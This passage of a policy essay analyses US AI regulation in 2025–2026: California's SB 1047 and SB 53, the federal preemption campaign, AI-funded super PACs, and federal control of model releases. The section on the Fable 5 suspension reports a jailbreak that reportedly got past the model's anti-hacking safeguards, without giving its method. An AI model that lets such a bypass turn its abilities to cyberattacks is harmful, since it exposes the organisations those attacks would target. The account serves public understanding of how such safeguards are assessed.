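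Winter and Bullock use nuclear technology to answer both sides. Excessive regulation of nuclear power plants may have caused many deaths by prolonging the use of dirtier fuels, but hardly anyone would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. If AI becomes militarily important, they argue, governments will eventually regulate it, and an unprepared government will do it badly. Recruiting experts and setting up secure channels takes years. They also concede to the critics that regulatory regimes are "much stickier" than people might expect, which is one reason they oppose strict rules now.

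Winter and Bullock would accept almost any cost in public money, even for a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted, because the benefits of a good transition to advanced AI would be so large. That calculation covers only the money spent on an unused agency. Ball's essay is about the risk that officials with expertise and little to do will find uses for their powers. Winter and Bullock suggest limiting what legislators delegate and keeping agencies answerable to elected politicians. Limiting delegation would help, but political oversight might not, since Ball expects much of the pressure to use those powers to come from elected politicians.

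Their plan is most persuasive where the new capacity produces knowledge, as a laboratory that tests models would, and less persuasive where it is legal authority to act later. They also doubt that state governments can handle detailed confidential reports securely and would leave those to the federal government. On that view, California's published frameworks are more useful than its private summaries of internal risks.

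### Regulating developers instead of models

Ball later worked with the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan on a different way to decide whom a law should cover. They argue that compute thresholds are the wrong test. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, improved its answers by computing for longer after a user asked a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. Compute is also hard to count. Regulators would have to decide, for instance, whether to include failed training runs or the computation used to create artificial training data, and two states might decide differently.

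Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore propose to regulate companies. Their sample law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. Legislators can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in training methods, so they would need to update the law less often. Startups would stay exempt. The law could also cover dangers that don't arise from a single model, such as a spy on the staff or the theft of a secret training method.

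Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss two weaknesses. A company might divide its spending among several subsidiaries, although courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat such groups as one firm. More seriously, cheap models behind the frontier could become dangerous too, a problem for which the two admit they have no very good answer. They recommend investing in defenses as well, because strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation.

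The proposal also does more to answer the claim about the market than the claim about the state. A spending threshold determines which companies officials regulate, but not what powers they have. The paper describes possible duties ranging from disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants undergo, without choosing among them. An official who can examine a company's hiring, security and internal decisions may end up with more influence than one who can examine only a finished model.

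SB 53 uses a compute threshold for its basic duties and a revenue threshold for the heavier ones. A test based on revenue can give very different results from one based on research spending. Suppose a startup has raised $2 billion and spends $1.5 billion of it developing a model, but has only $50 million in sales. It would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, while Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample law would cover it fully. California's choice puts less of a burden on a well-funded challenger, but the public would learn much less about a model that might be as capable as OpenAI's.

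### What followed SB 53

California's legislature approved a release ban, a shutdown requirement and annual audits in SB 1047 in 2024, then passed SB 53 in 2025 without any of them. No official lost a power, though, because SB 1047 never took effect. The claim that regulation ratchets up can therefore be tested only from SB 53 onward.

New York's legislature had already approved a similar bill, the RAISE Act, when Newsom signed SB 53, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Winter and Bullock describe it as mainly a transparency law for frontier developers. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, a fifth of the time California allows, and creates an office for frontier AI in the state's Department of Financial Services. Developers must register from November 2026 and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining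 AI impacts on workforce* (2026) and Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office is close to the one Ball imagined, so its first few years will be a good test of his argument.

SB 315 in Illinois goes further by requiring audits. California also took up outside checks again in September 2026, with SB 813 and AB 1405. In their 2025 versions, SB 813 would have let private organizations certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors. Duties have therefore grown from publishing safety plans toward outside checks on those plans. Winter and Bullock recommend audits as the next step once transparency rules are in place, and they report that some leading AI companies have asked for audits. Critics have reason to look closely at rules that incumbents request.

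An audit requirement doesn't by itself give officials the power to approve models, but it comes closer if the law penalizes a bad audit or lets officials decide who may work as an auditor. Even a voluntary certificate can become hard to do without once insurers and large customers expect it. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both reserve their main duties for large developers, so the early growth in regulation has not hurt the smallest firms.

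New evidence of harm explains only part of this growth. SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 813 and AB 1405 all date from before the break-ins of summer 2026, and SB 1047 already included audits. That fits Higgs's observation that governments often adopt old proposals when circumstances become favorable. But the case for checking developers' claims became stronger in 2026. Winter and Bullock could point in April to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, and by September AI agents had broken into outside organizations.

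The spread of similar laws also differs from the process Higgs described. Separate legislatures copied and extended one another's work, and voters in each state can reverse their own law. California officials didn't use SB 53 to acquire new powers in New York or Illinois. The burden still grows for a developer that has to comply everywhere. David Sacks has blamed Anthropic for encouraging the spread of state rules.

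SB 53 partly limits that burden. It overrides newer local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal incident-reporting standard. The state must withdraw that option if the federal standard no longer qualifies.

### Power and cost under the two bills

SB 1047 would have given officials enough discretion to lend moderate support to the claim that early AI regulation is a power grab by the state. A court would have made the final decision about an unsafe model, but the attorney general could have sued over loosely defined harms, and a state agency could have changed the compute threshold each year with the board's approval. SB 53 gives officials less discretion, so it supports the claim only weakly. They can receive reports, pass them to other authorities and fine a company that breaks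 its published commitments.

Both bills impose compliance costs on larger companies, and neither would have put heavy duties on an ordinary startup. SB 53 probably costs the leading developers little, because the legislature found that they had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. This head start is also their main advantage under the bill, since a challenger whose revenue passes $500 million has to write and follow a framework for the first time, while its older rivals only have to keep theirs up to date. The expense is unlikely to put a company of that size out of business.

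The available cost figures mostly concern the government. The California Senate Rules Committee reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on SB 53 in its first year and $2 million a year after that, including eight staff positions. The nearest estimate for companies concerns a proposed federal rule under Biden's order. Winter and Bullock, who support such rules, put its total burden at about five companies each sending one email every few months. Their estimate leaves out the work of testing models and preparing the information.

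The enforcement record will take longer to judge. Starting January 1, 2027, a year after SB 53 took effect, the Office of Emergency Services must publish summaries of reported incidents, and the attorney general must publish summaries of whistleblower reports. Both will combine cases and remove names. The summaries may show how often developers report problems, but outsiders will find it hard to tell from them whether the state treated large and small companies alike.

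## The campaign to block state AI laws

As more states passed AI laws, many technology companies and their allies in Washington asked for federal preemption. Each side accuses the other of a power grab. Supporters of preemption say that a few large states, encouraged by Anthropic, are writing rules for the whole country. Opponents say that the White House and the industry want to take away the states' power to regulate AI and put nothing in its place.

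### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt was a clause in the tax and spending bill that the House passed by one vote in May 2025. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. It offered no federal rules as a replacement, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The House vote is poor evidence of support for the idea, because the clause took up only a few paragraphs of a very long bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have opposed it.

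In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the clause as a condition on federal broadband money. He and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee then agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws, including those on child safety, but Blackburn soon withdrew from the deal. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. The margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz himself voted for removal after the deal collapsed.

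*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican lawmakers were circulating new preemption language by November 2025. They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress passed that bill without it.

### Sacks's charge against Anthropic

Between the two attempts, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." In the same X post, on October 14, 2025, he wrote that the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups.

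He was responding to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had described advanced AI as a mysterious creature, not a predictable machine, and admitted he was afraid of it. Two weeks before the essay appeared, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, California's transparency law, which Anthropic had endorsed.

Clark called the attack perplexing and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects. Dario Amodei gave a fuller answer a week later. He wrote that Anthropic would prefer one national standard and that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that Anthropic had no reason to harm startups, because they were among its most important customers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and Microsoft board member, called Anthropic one of the good guys.

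Sacks was right that Anthropic had supported a state law that might benefit it. Amodei's point about startups is a good answer for small customers, but it leaves out the mid-sized developers trying to catch up with Anthropic, which SB 53 is most likely to burden. Hoffman's opinion of Anthropic's character is irrelevant to that burden.

The claim that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation is much weaker. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, most of them narrow. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other sexual images made without consent, and 17 regulated AI in political advertising. Colorado's law, the broadest of that year, came out of a working group of legislators from several states. In 2026, Sacks nevertheless made a similar argument against plans for a federal testing agency.

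### The December 2025 order

After Congress declined to act, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. It called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and directed federal agencies to pressure the states until Congress adopted one. The order could not cancel a state law by itself.

The order directed the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to part of the money left over from a federal broadband program, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. A state that already had such a law might keep a grant by promising not to enforce it. The order also called on the Federal Communications Commission to consider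 a national disclosure standard that would override state ones, and on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law against deceptive business practices overrides state rules that make AI models alter truthful answers.

The order's exceptions for child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI applied only to the legislation that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The order did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

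The broadband money gave the administration strong leverage over states. About $21 billion of the program's $42.45 billion remained after officials had approved the states' plans (Broadband Breakfast, *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*, 2026). New Hampshire had received $18.6 million to build networks and had nearly $200 million left for other purposes (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). As of September 30, 2026, the administration hadn't said how states could use their remaining money. The Commerce Department also missed its March deadline for the list of onerous laws (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). The delay may reflect legal caution or disorganization. Either way, state legislators who wanted to pass an AI law had to guess how much it might cost their state.

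Colorado faced the first lawsuit. Its law required developers and users of AI to guard against discrimination in decisions about things like loans, jobs and housing. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) moved to join the case on April 24, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint did not discuss the law's effects on other states, although the order had listed interference with interstate commerce as one ground for such suits. xAI's complaint had made that argument.

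No court ruled on either suit before Colorado replaced the law on May 14 with a narrower one based on notices to consumers. The suits may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis had doubted the original law from the start and had called a special session in August 2025 to revise it.

The White House also pressured legislators directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House, had proposed a bill much like SB 53. In February 2026 the administration wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent and then died in the state senate. In June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI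 evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters.

The FTC acted on its part of the order on July 1 by voting 2 to 0 to seek comments on a draft statement that federal regulation preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

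### From the March framework to a federal floor

On March 20, 2026, the White House published a framework of recommendations to Congress. The recommendations were not binding and called for preemption in selected areas, according to *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026). The White House also warned Congress against vague standards and open-ended liability. The framework covered child safety, data centers, scams and national security, according to *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (DLA Piper, 2026). Unlike the House moratorium, it proposed some federal policy to accompany the limits on states.

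In June a bipartisan House draft proposed to preempt state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Fiefia was among 203 state lawmakers from 42 states who signed a letter against a three-year freeze. They feared that companies would use the freeze in court to get other state measures struck down.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would have barred states from placing new duties on AI developers concerning transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected minors and regulated the businesses that use AI.

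In November Trahan proposed to change that part of the bill into a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. If a federal law gave developers seven days to report an incident, a ceiling would make seven days the rule everywhere. A floor would override California's 15-day limit but leave New York's 72-hour limit in force. Deadlines are easy to compare. A state law that requires audits but has small fines would be much harder to compare with a federal law that has large fines but no audits, and a court would probably have to decide which protects the public more.

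### The rival political committees

AI companies' executives and investors have financed both sides of the fight over state laws. Leading the Future, a group of political committees formed in August 2025, favors light federal regulation. Public First, founded months later to oppose it, favors stricter rules. The main committees on each side are super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

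*AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) takes donors' names from election filings and press reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analyzes the committees' federal filings. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit, 2026), a syndicated Bloomberg story, gives the committees' totals after the election.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
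|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife, $25 million; Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each in 2025 | Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Spending on the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided when Bloomberg reported | 10 of 17 |

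Sledge reports that Anthropic has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on the condition that the money not go to elections. The nonprofit can still use it to argue for regulation. Reuters reported a gift of $20 million in July 2026.

Bores, who had written New York's RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress that June, although his supporters outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. The victory also hurt Leading the Future. OpenAI employees protested, Brockman withdrew a planned gift of another $25 million, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not give again. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to competitive general-election races. The committees' win records are hard to compare because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats.

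*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million in total during the campaign, mainly to Republicans. Much of that money probably had little to do with state AI laws, but the sum is a reason to take the investors' influence as seriously as Anthropic's.

### After the November elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The new House members will include Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original law. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) says congressional preemption is far less likely than before, because most Democratic proposals treat federal rules as a minimum that states can exceed. Lau and colleagues cite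 a Politico report that Trahan may advance her revised bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

Democrats will still need 60 votes in the Senate for most bills, and two-thirds of both houses to override a veto. Londono's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the threat of a veto as a chance to pass modest rules that don't hold back innovation. Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026) points out that the December order and its task force remain in place. For now, states can keep passing AI laws and the administration can keep challenging them.

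### The cost of fifty rulebooks

The best argument for preemption is that differing state laws multiply fixed compliance costs, which take a larger share of revenue at small companies. Suppose each state's law costs a company $40,000 a year in legal advice and paperwork. If 20 states pass different laws, a company with $20 million in annual revenue pays $800,000 a year, or 4 percent of its revenue. A single national law that cost $100,000 a year to follow would reduce that to 0.5 percent.

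A company can often save money by following the strictest law everywhere, but this doesn't work when laws conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but limit the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. He warned that small businesses might leave states where compliance became too difficult.

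CCIA's chief economist counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate is mostly a forecast of economic growth and depends on the association's own assumptions.

More fundamentally, the argument about small firms applies poorly to the frontier laws. SB 53 and Fiefia's bill reserved their heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, so blocking such laws would mainly save money for large companies. The original Colorado law was a better example of the problem, because it also applied to businesses that used AI to make decisions about people. But the FRONTIER Act would let states keep regulating those businesses, so many small firms would still face different rules in different states.

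### Capture and the record of past preemption

Opponents of preemption reply that one federal rulemaker is easier to capture than 50 legislatures. If Congress alone decides, a company that wants weak rules has to win only once. Otherwise, the industry must keep fighting state by state, and it sometimes loses. In 2026 CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in Connecticut and then asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it.

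State legislatures can be captured, as Stigler's evidence on truck weight limits suggests. But leaving regulation to the states prevents one captured legislature from setting weak rules for everyone, though a large state can still impose costs on companies elsewhere.

Opponents also object to blocking state laws without a federal law to replace them. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress has rarely done this with a new technology.

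| Technology | What prompted Congress | What Congress put in place |
|---|---|---|
| Air travel, 1958 | Fatal crashes between military and civilian aircraft flying under separate rules | A federal agency with exclusive control over airspace rules |
| Car emissions, 1965–1967 | Other states began to consider limits after California adopted the first | Federal limits, with a possible waiver for California |
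| Food labels, 1990 | Many states were considering labeling bills | Strict federal rules that states could enforce but not change |
| Genetically modified food, 2016 | Vermont's labeling law took effect, and about half the states had similar proposals | A much weaker federal labeling standard |

The closest precedent for preemption meant to keep regulation light is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which reduced federal economic regulation and barred states from controlling fares, routes and services, but kept federal safety rules for aircraft. The moratorium would have left AI developers with no comparable federal rules. It might also have been unconstitutional, because the Supreme Court has held that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also regulates the private companies involved.

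When Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote in September 2025, conflicting state rules for model developers were a plausible threat that had not yet materialized. Under the moratorium, Congress would therefore have acted before the harm had clearly occurred. They thought preemption makes most sense after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before states become attached to them. California, New York and Illinois now set different duties for frontier developers, so the country is closer to that point than it was in 2025, at least for model development. Fu and Phillips-Robins considered model development the area with the strongest case for federal rules, because the market is national and the federal government has more of the necessary expertise.

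They also warned supporters of preemption that a single national regulator can delay new inventions, as critics say of the Food and Drug Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Someone who fears a federal licensing agency has reason to be wary of concentrating all AI regulation in Washington. Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and matters such as fraud and deepfakes to the states.

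### Preemption as a power grab

The December order gave federal officials considerable discretion over states rather than companies. They decide which laws are onerous, which to challenge in court and which grants to put at risk. Sacks had publicly accused one developer of capturing state governments, and he could help choose which state laws to target because his office had a consulting role in nearly every step. The FRONTIER Act would leave less to officials' judgment, because its text specifies the areas in which federal law prevails.

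Preemption would mainly hurt people who lose a state law's protection and states that lose grants for keeping one. Large developers would gain the most if Congress blocked the frontier laws. Their trade associations and investors in AI have asked for preemption, while privacy advocates and state lawmakers from both parties have fought it. Anthropic opposed the moratorium but favors a national standard, and OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against state rules. The industry is divided on this issue, so critics are wrong here to describe incumbents as united behind regulation.

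Federal power over state AI laws has grown less than the White House wanted. Congress twice rejected a broad ban on such laws, and the administration missed its own deadlines. But the order remains in force, and Trump will be in office until January 2029. Even if the order is later revoked, a president who favored strict AI rules could use the same lawsuits and grant conditions against states that refused to adopt them.

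## US government control of model releases in 2026

While attacking state AI laws as too burdensome, the White House was also taking control of how leading developers released their models. In the first half of 2026, federal officials blacklisted one developer, asked two developers to limit access to new models, and used export law in a way that took two models offline worldwide. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so officials relied on older laws or informal requests.

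| Date in 2026 | What happened | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| February | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk | Supply-chain laws, which Anthropic disputes in two courts |
| Around the end of April | The White House asks Anthropic not to widen access to Claude Mythos | None |
| May 21 | The White House calls off the signing of an order on testing models before release | None needed, since testing would have been voluntary |
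| June 2 | Trump signs a revised version | The president's authority over federal agencies |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export law, read in a new way |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | None cited |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts its restrictions on Anthropic's models | The same export law |

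### The Pentagon dispute and the Mythos request

The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump then ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labeled it a supply-chain risk. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that no American company had received that label before.

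Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation, and the first rulings conflicted. On March 26, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for Anthropic and criticized the Pentagon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026). On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to pause the "supply chain risk" label, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" during the case, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Under the two rulings, Anthropic could not take Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies, MeriTalk reported. Defense contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

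In August a judge blocked the blacklist, but the Pentagon kept calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to the OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026). The Pentagon may have been relying on a second designation, made under a different statute, which Anthropic was still fighting in the appeals court.

The Pentagon's refusal to use Claude gave it no new control over AI, since any customer may stop buying a product. The label went further because it also restricted what private contractors could use.

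The government's first known attempt to control a release concerned Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The model was so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. When Anthropic wanted to admit more organizations, the White House asked it not to. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* cites two reasons reported by The Wall Street Journal. Officials feared that the model would reach the wrong hands, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both the government and more customers. The second reason has little to do with public safety and reflects the government's interest, as a large customer, in being served first.

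No law gave the White House power to block the expansion. Anthropic could have expanded anyway, at the risk of making a bad relationship worse, but it complied. Dean Ball, who had warned about regulators' incentives during the SB 1047 debate, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime." Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, thought the White House's refusal did little harm in this case but worried about the precedent. He argued that informal decisions can be worse than formal regulation because they favor people with connections, according to the blogger thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*.

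### A vetting order, dropped and then revived

In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements. The tests gave officials information but had no formal consequences for a release.

The White House also drafted an executive order to make this testing more systematic. It invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21, then canceled it about three hours before the start, when some guests were already flying to Washington. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, who had left his White House post, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly told Trump that some in the industry feared voluntary review would turn into licensing and slow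 the country down against China. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order.

The draft order would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before release. Chilson pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months, so reviewers could easily have fallen behind. Frazier and Rozenshtein accepted this drawback because they thought that, without the order, officials would still intervene in AI through private, case-by-case arrangements, without stable rules.

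Trump signed a nearly identical order on June 2. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes: the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30, and the Secretary of Commerce was added to the officials to be consulted. Some in the industry had wanted a 14-day maximum.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order published in the Federal Register in 2026, has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may then give the government early access to these models and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who receive them before the public does.

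The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on model releases authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance. The disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later provision leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer could not have sued on the ground that the government had promised to keep the process voluntary.

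### How a ban on foreign nationals reached every customer

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a more capable model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to block all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

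Anthropic turned both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans. The directive took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Checking passports at sign-up would not have solved the problem, because many people use a model through other companies' software. Suppose an Ohio hospital has built Fable into its scheduling program. Anthropic receives a request from the hospital's account and cannot tell whether the nurse who typed it is a citizen or a Canadian on a work visa. Greenberg Traurig warned businesses in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could cover internal tools, autonomous agents and any other system that passed requests to the models.

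The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, such as equipment that inspectors can track by serial number. Anthropic's servers did turn out to be a chokepoint, but it blocked Americans as well as foreigners.

### The government's security case

The letter contained no specific account of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The fullest public explanation came from Sacks, who no longer spoke for the White House. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes it. By his account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable that got around its safeguards. Sacks said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem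 or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, they turned to export controls as a last resort.

Much of this case rests on facts that Anthropic accepts. Fable and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep users of the public version from using those abilities, and Anthropic admits that nobody can yet make them perfect. An official who heard from a major technology company that the safeguards had failed could not know that evening how serious the failure was. If it was serious, foreign intelligence services might have used the model for days while experts argued about the failure.

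*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an analysis by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the same reasoning, in which officials stop the export first and settle the technical merits later. Amazon's role also makes the warning more credible, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had money to lose.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor flaws that were already known. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had written code showing how to exploit a flaw, a detail its first statement had left out. But it said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the ban barely reduced attackers' ability to hack, because anyone who lost access to Fable could have switched to a model beyond the reach of American export law.

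Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong incentive to play down the problem. But it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the safeguards from before and after the ban and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's experts did not share the alarm that led to the directive.

Part of the difficulty was that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if other models could do the same work. Anthropic is drafting the standard with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so some of the largest companies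 may end up defining which jailbreaks officials treat as dangerous.

The government had a stronger case for a brief suspension than for the directive it issued. Its ban on all foreigners cut off allied governments and companies that were using the models for defense. Rozenshtein observed that the ban also covered foreign researchers at Anthropic whose help the company might have needed to fix the problem.

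### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the breadth of this order was unprecedented.

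Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm found some factual basis for concern about those services, but no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person regardless of country.

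A larger legal problem is whether someone who uses a chatbot receives an export at all. Under the regulations, a company can export controlled technology without sending anything abroad, for example by showing it to a foreign engineer in California (a "deemed export"). But a person who asks Fable a question receives only the answer, not the model's parameters or source code. In three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. The House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought existing law did not cover it.

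The letter's legal basis was arguable but weak. The department could argue that rivals can train their own models on a leading model's replies, a method called distillation, so access may eventually transfer some of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* disputed this. It compared distillation to working backward from a finished program to its source code, which is also possible but laborious, and noted that the regulations do not treat the release of a finished program as a deemed export. Rozenshtein suggested that individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, might count as controlled technology, but the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

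Anthropic had little chance to contest the directive before it took effect. It could in principle apply for a license, but only from the department that had just imposed the restriction. The company chose to comply and negotiate. The only court challenge in the public accounts came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which had employees in Canada. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a federal court in Washington on June 23 to cancel the directive. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

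### GPT-5.6, the reversal and testing since June

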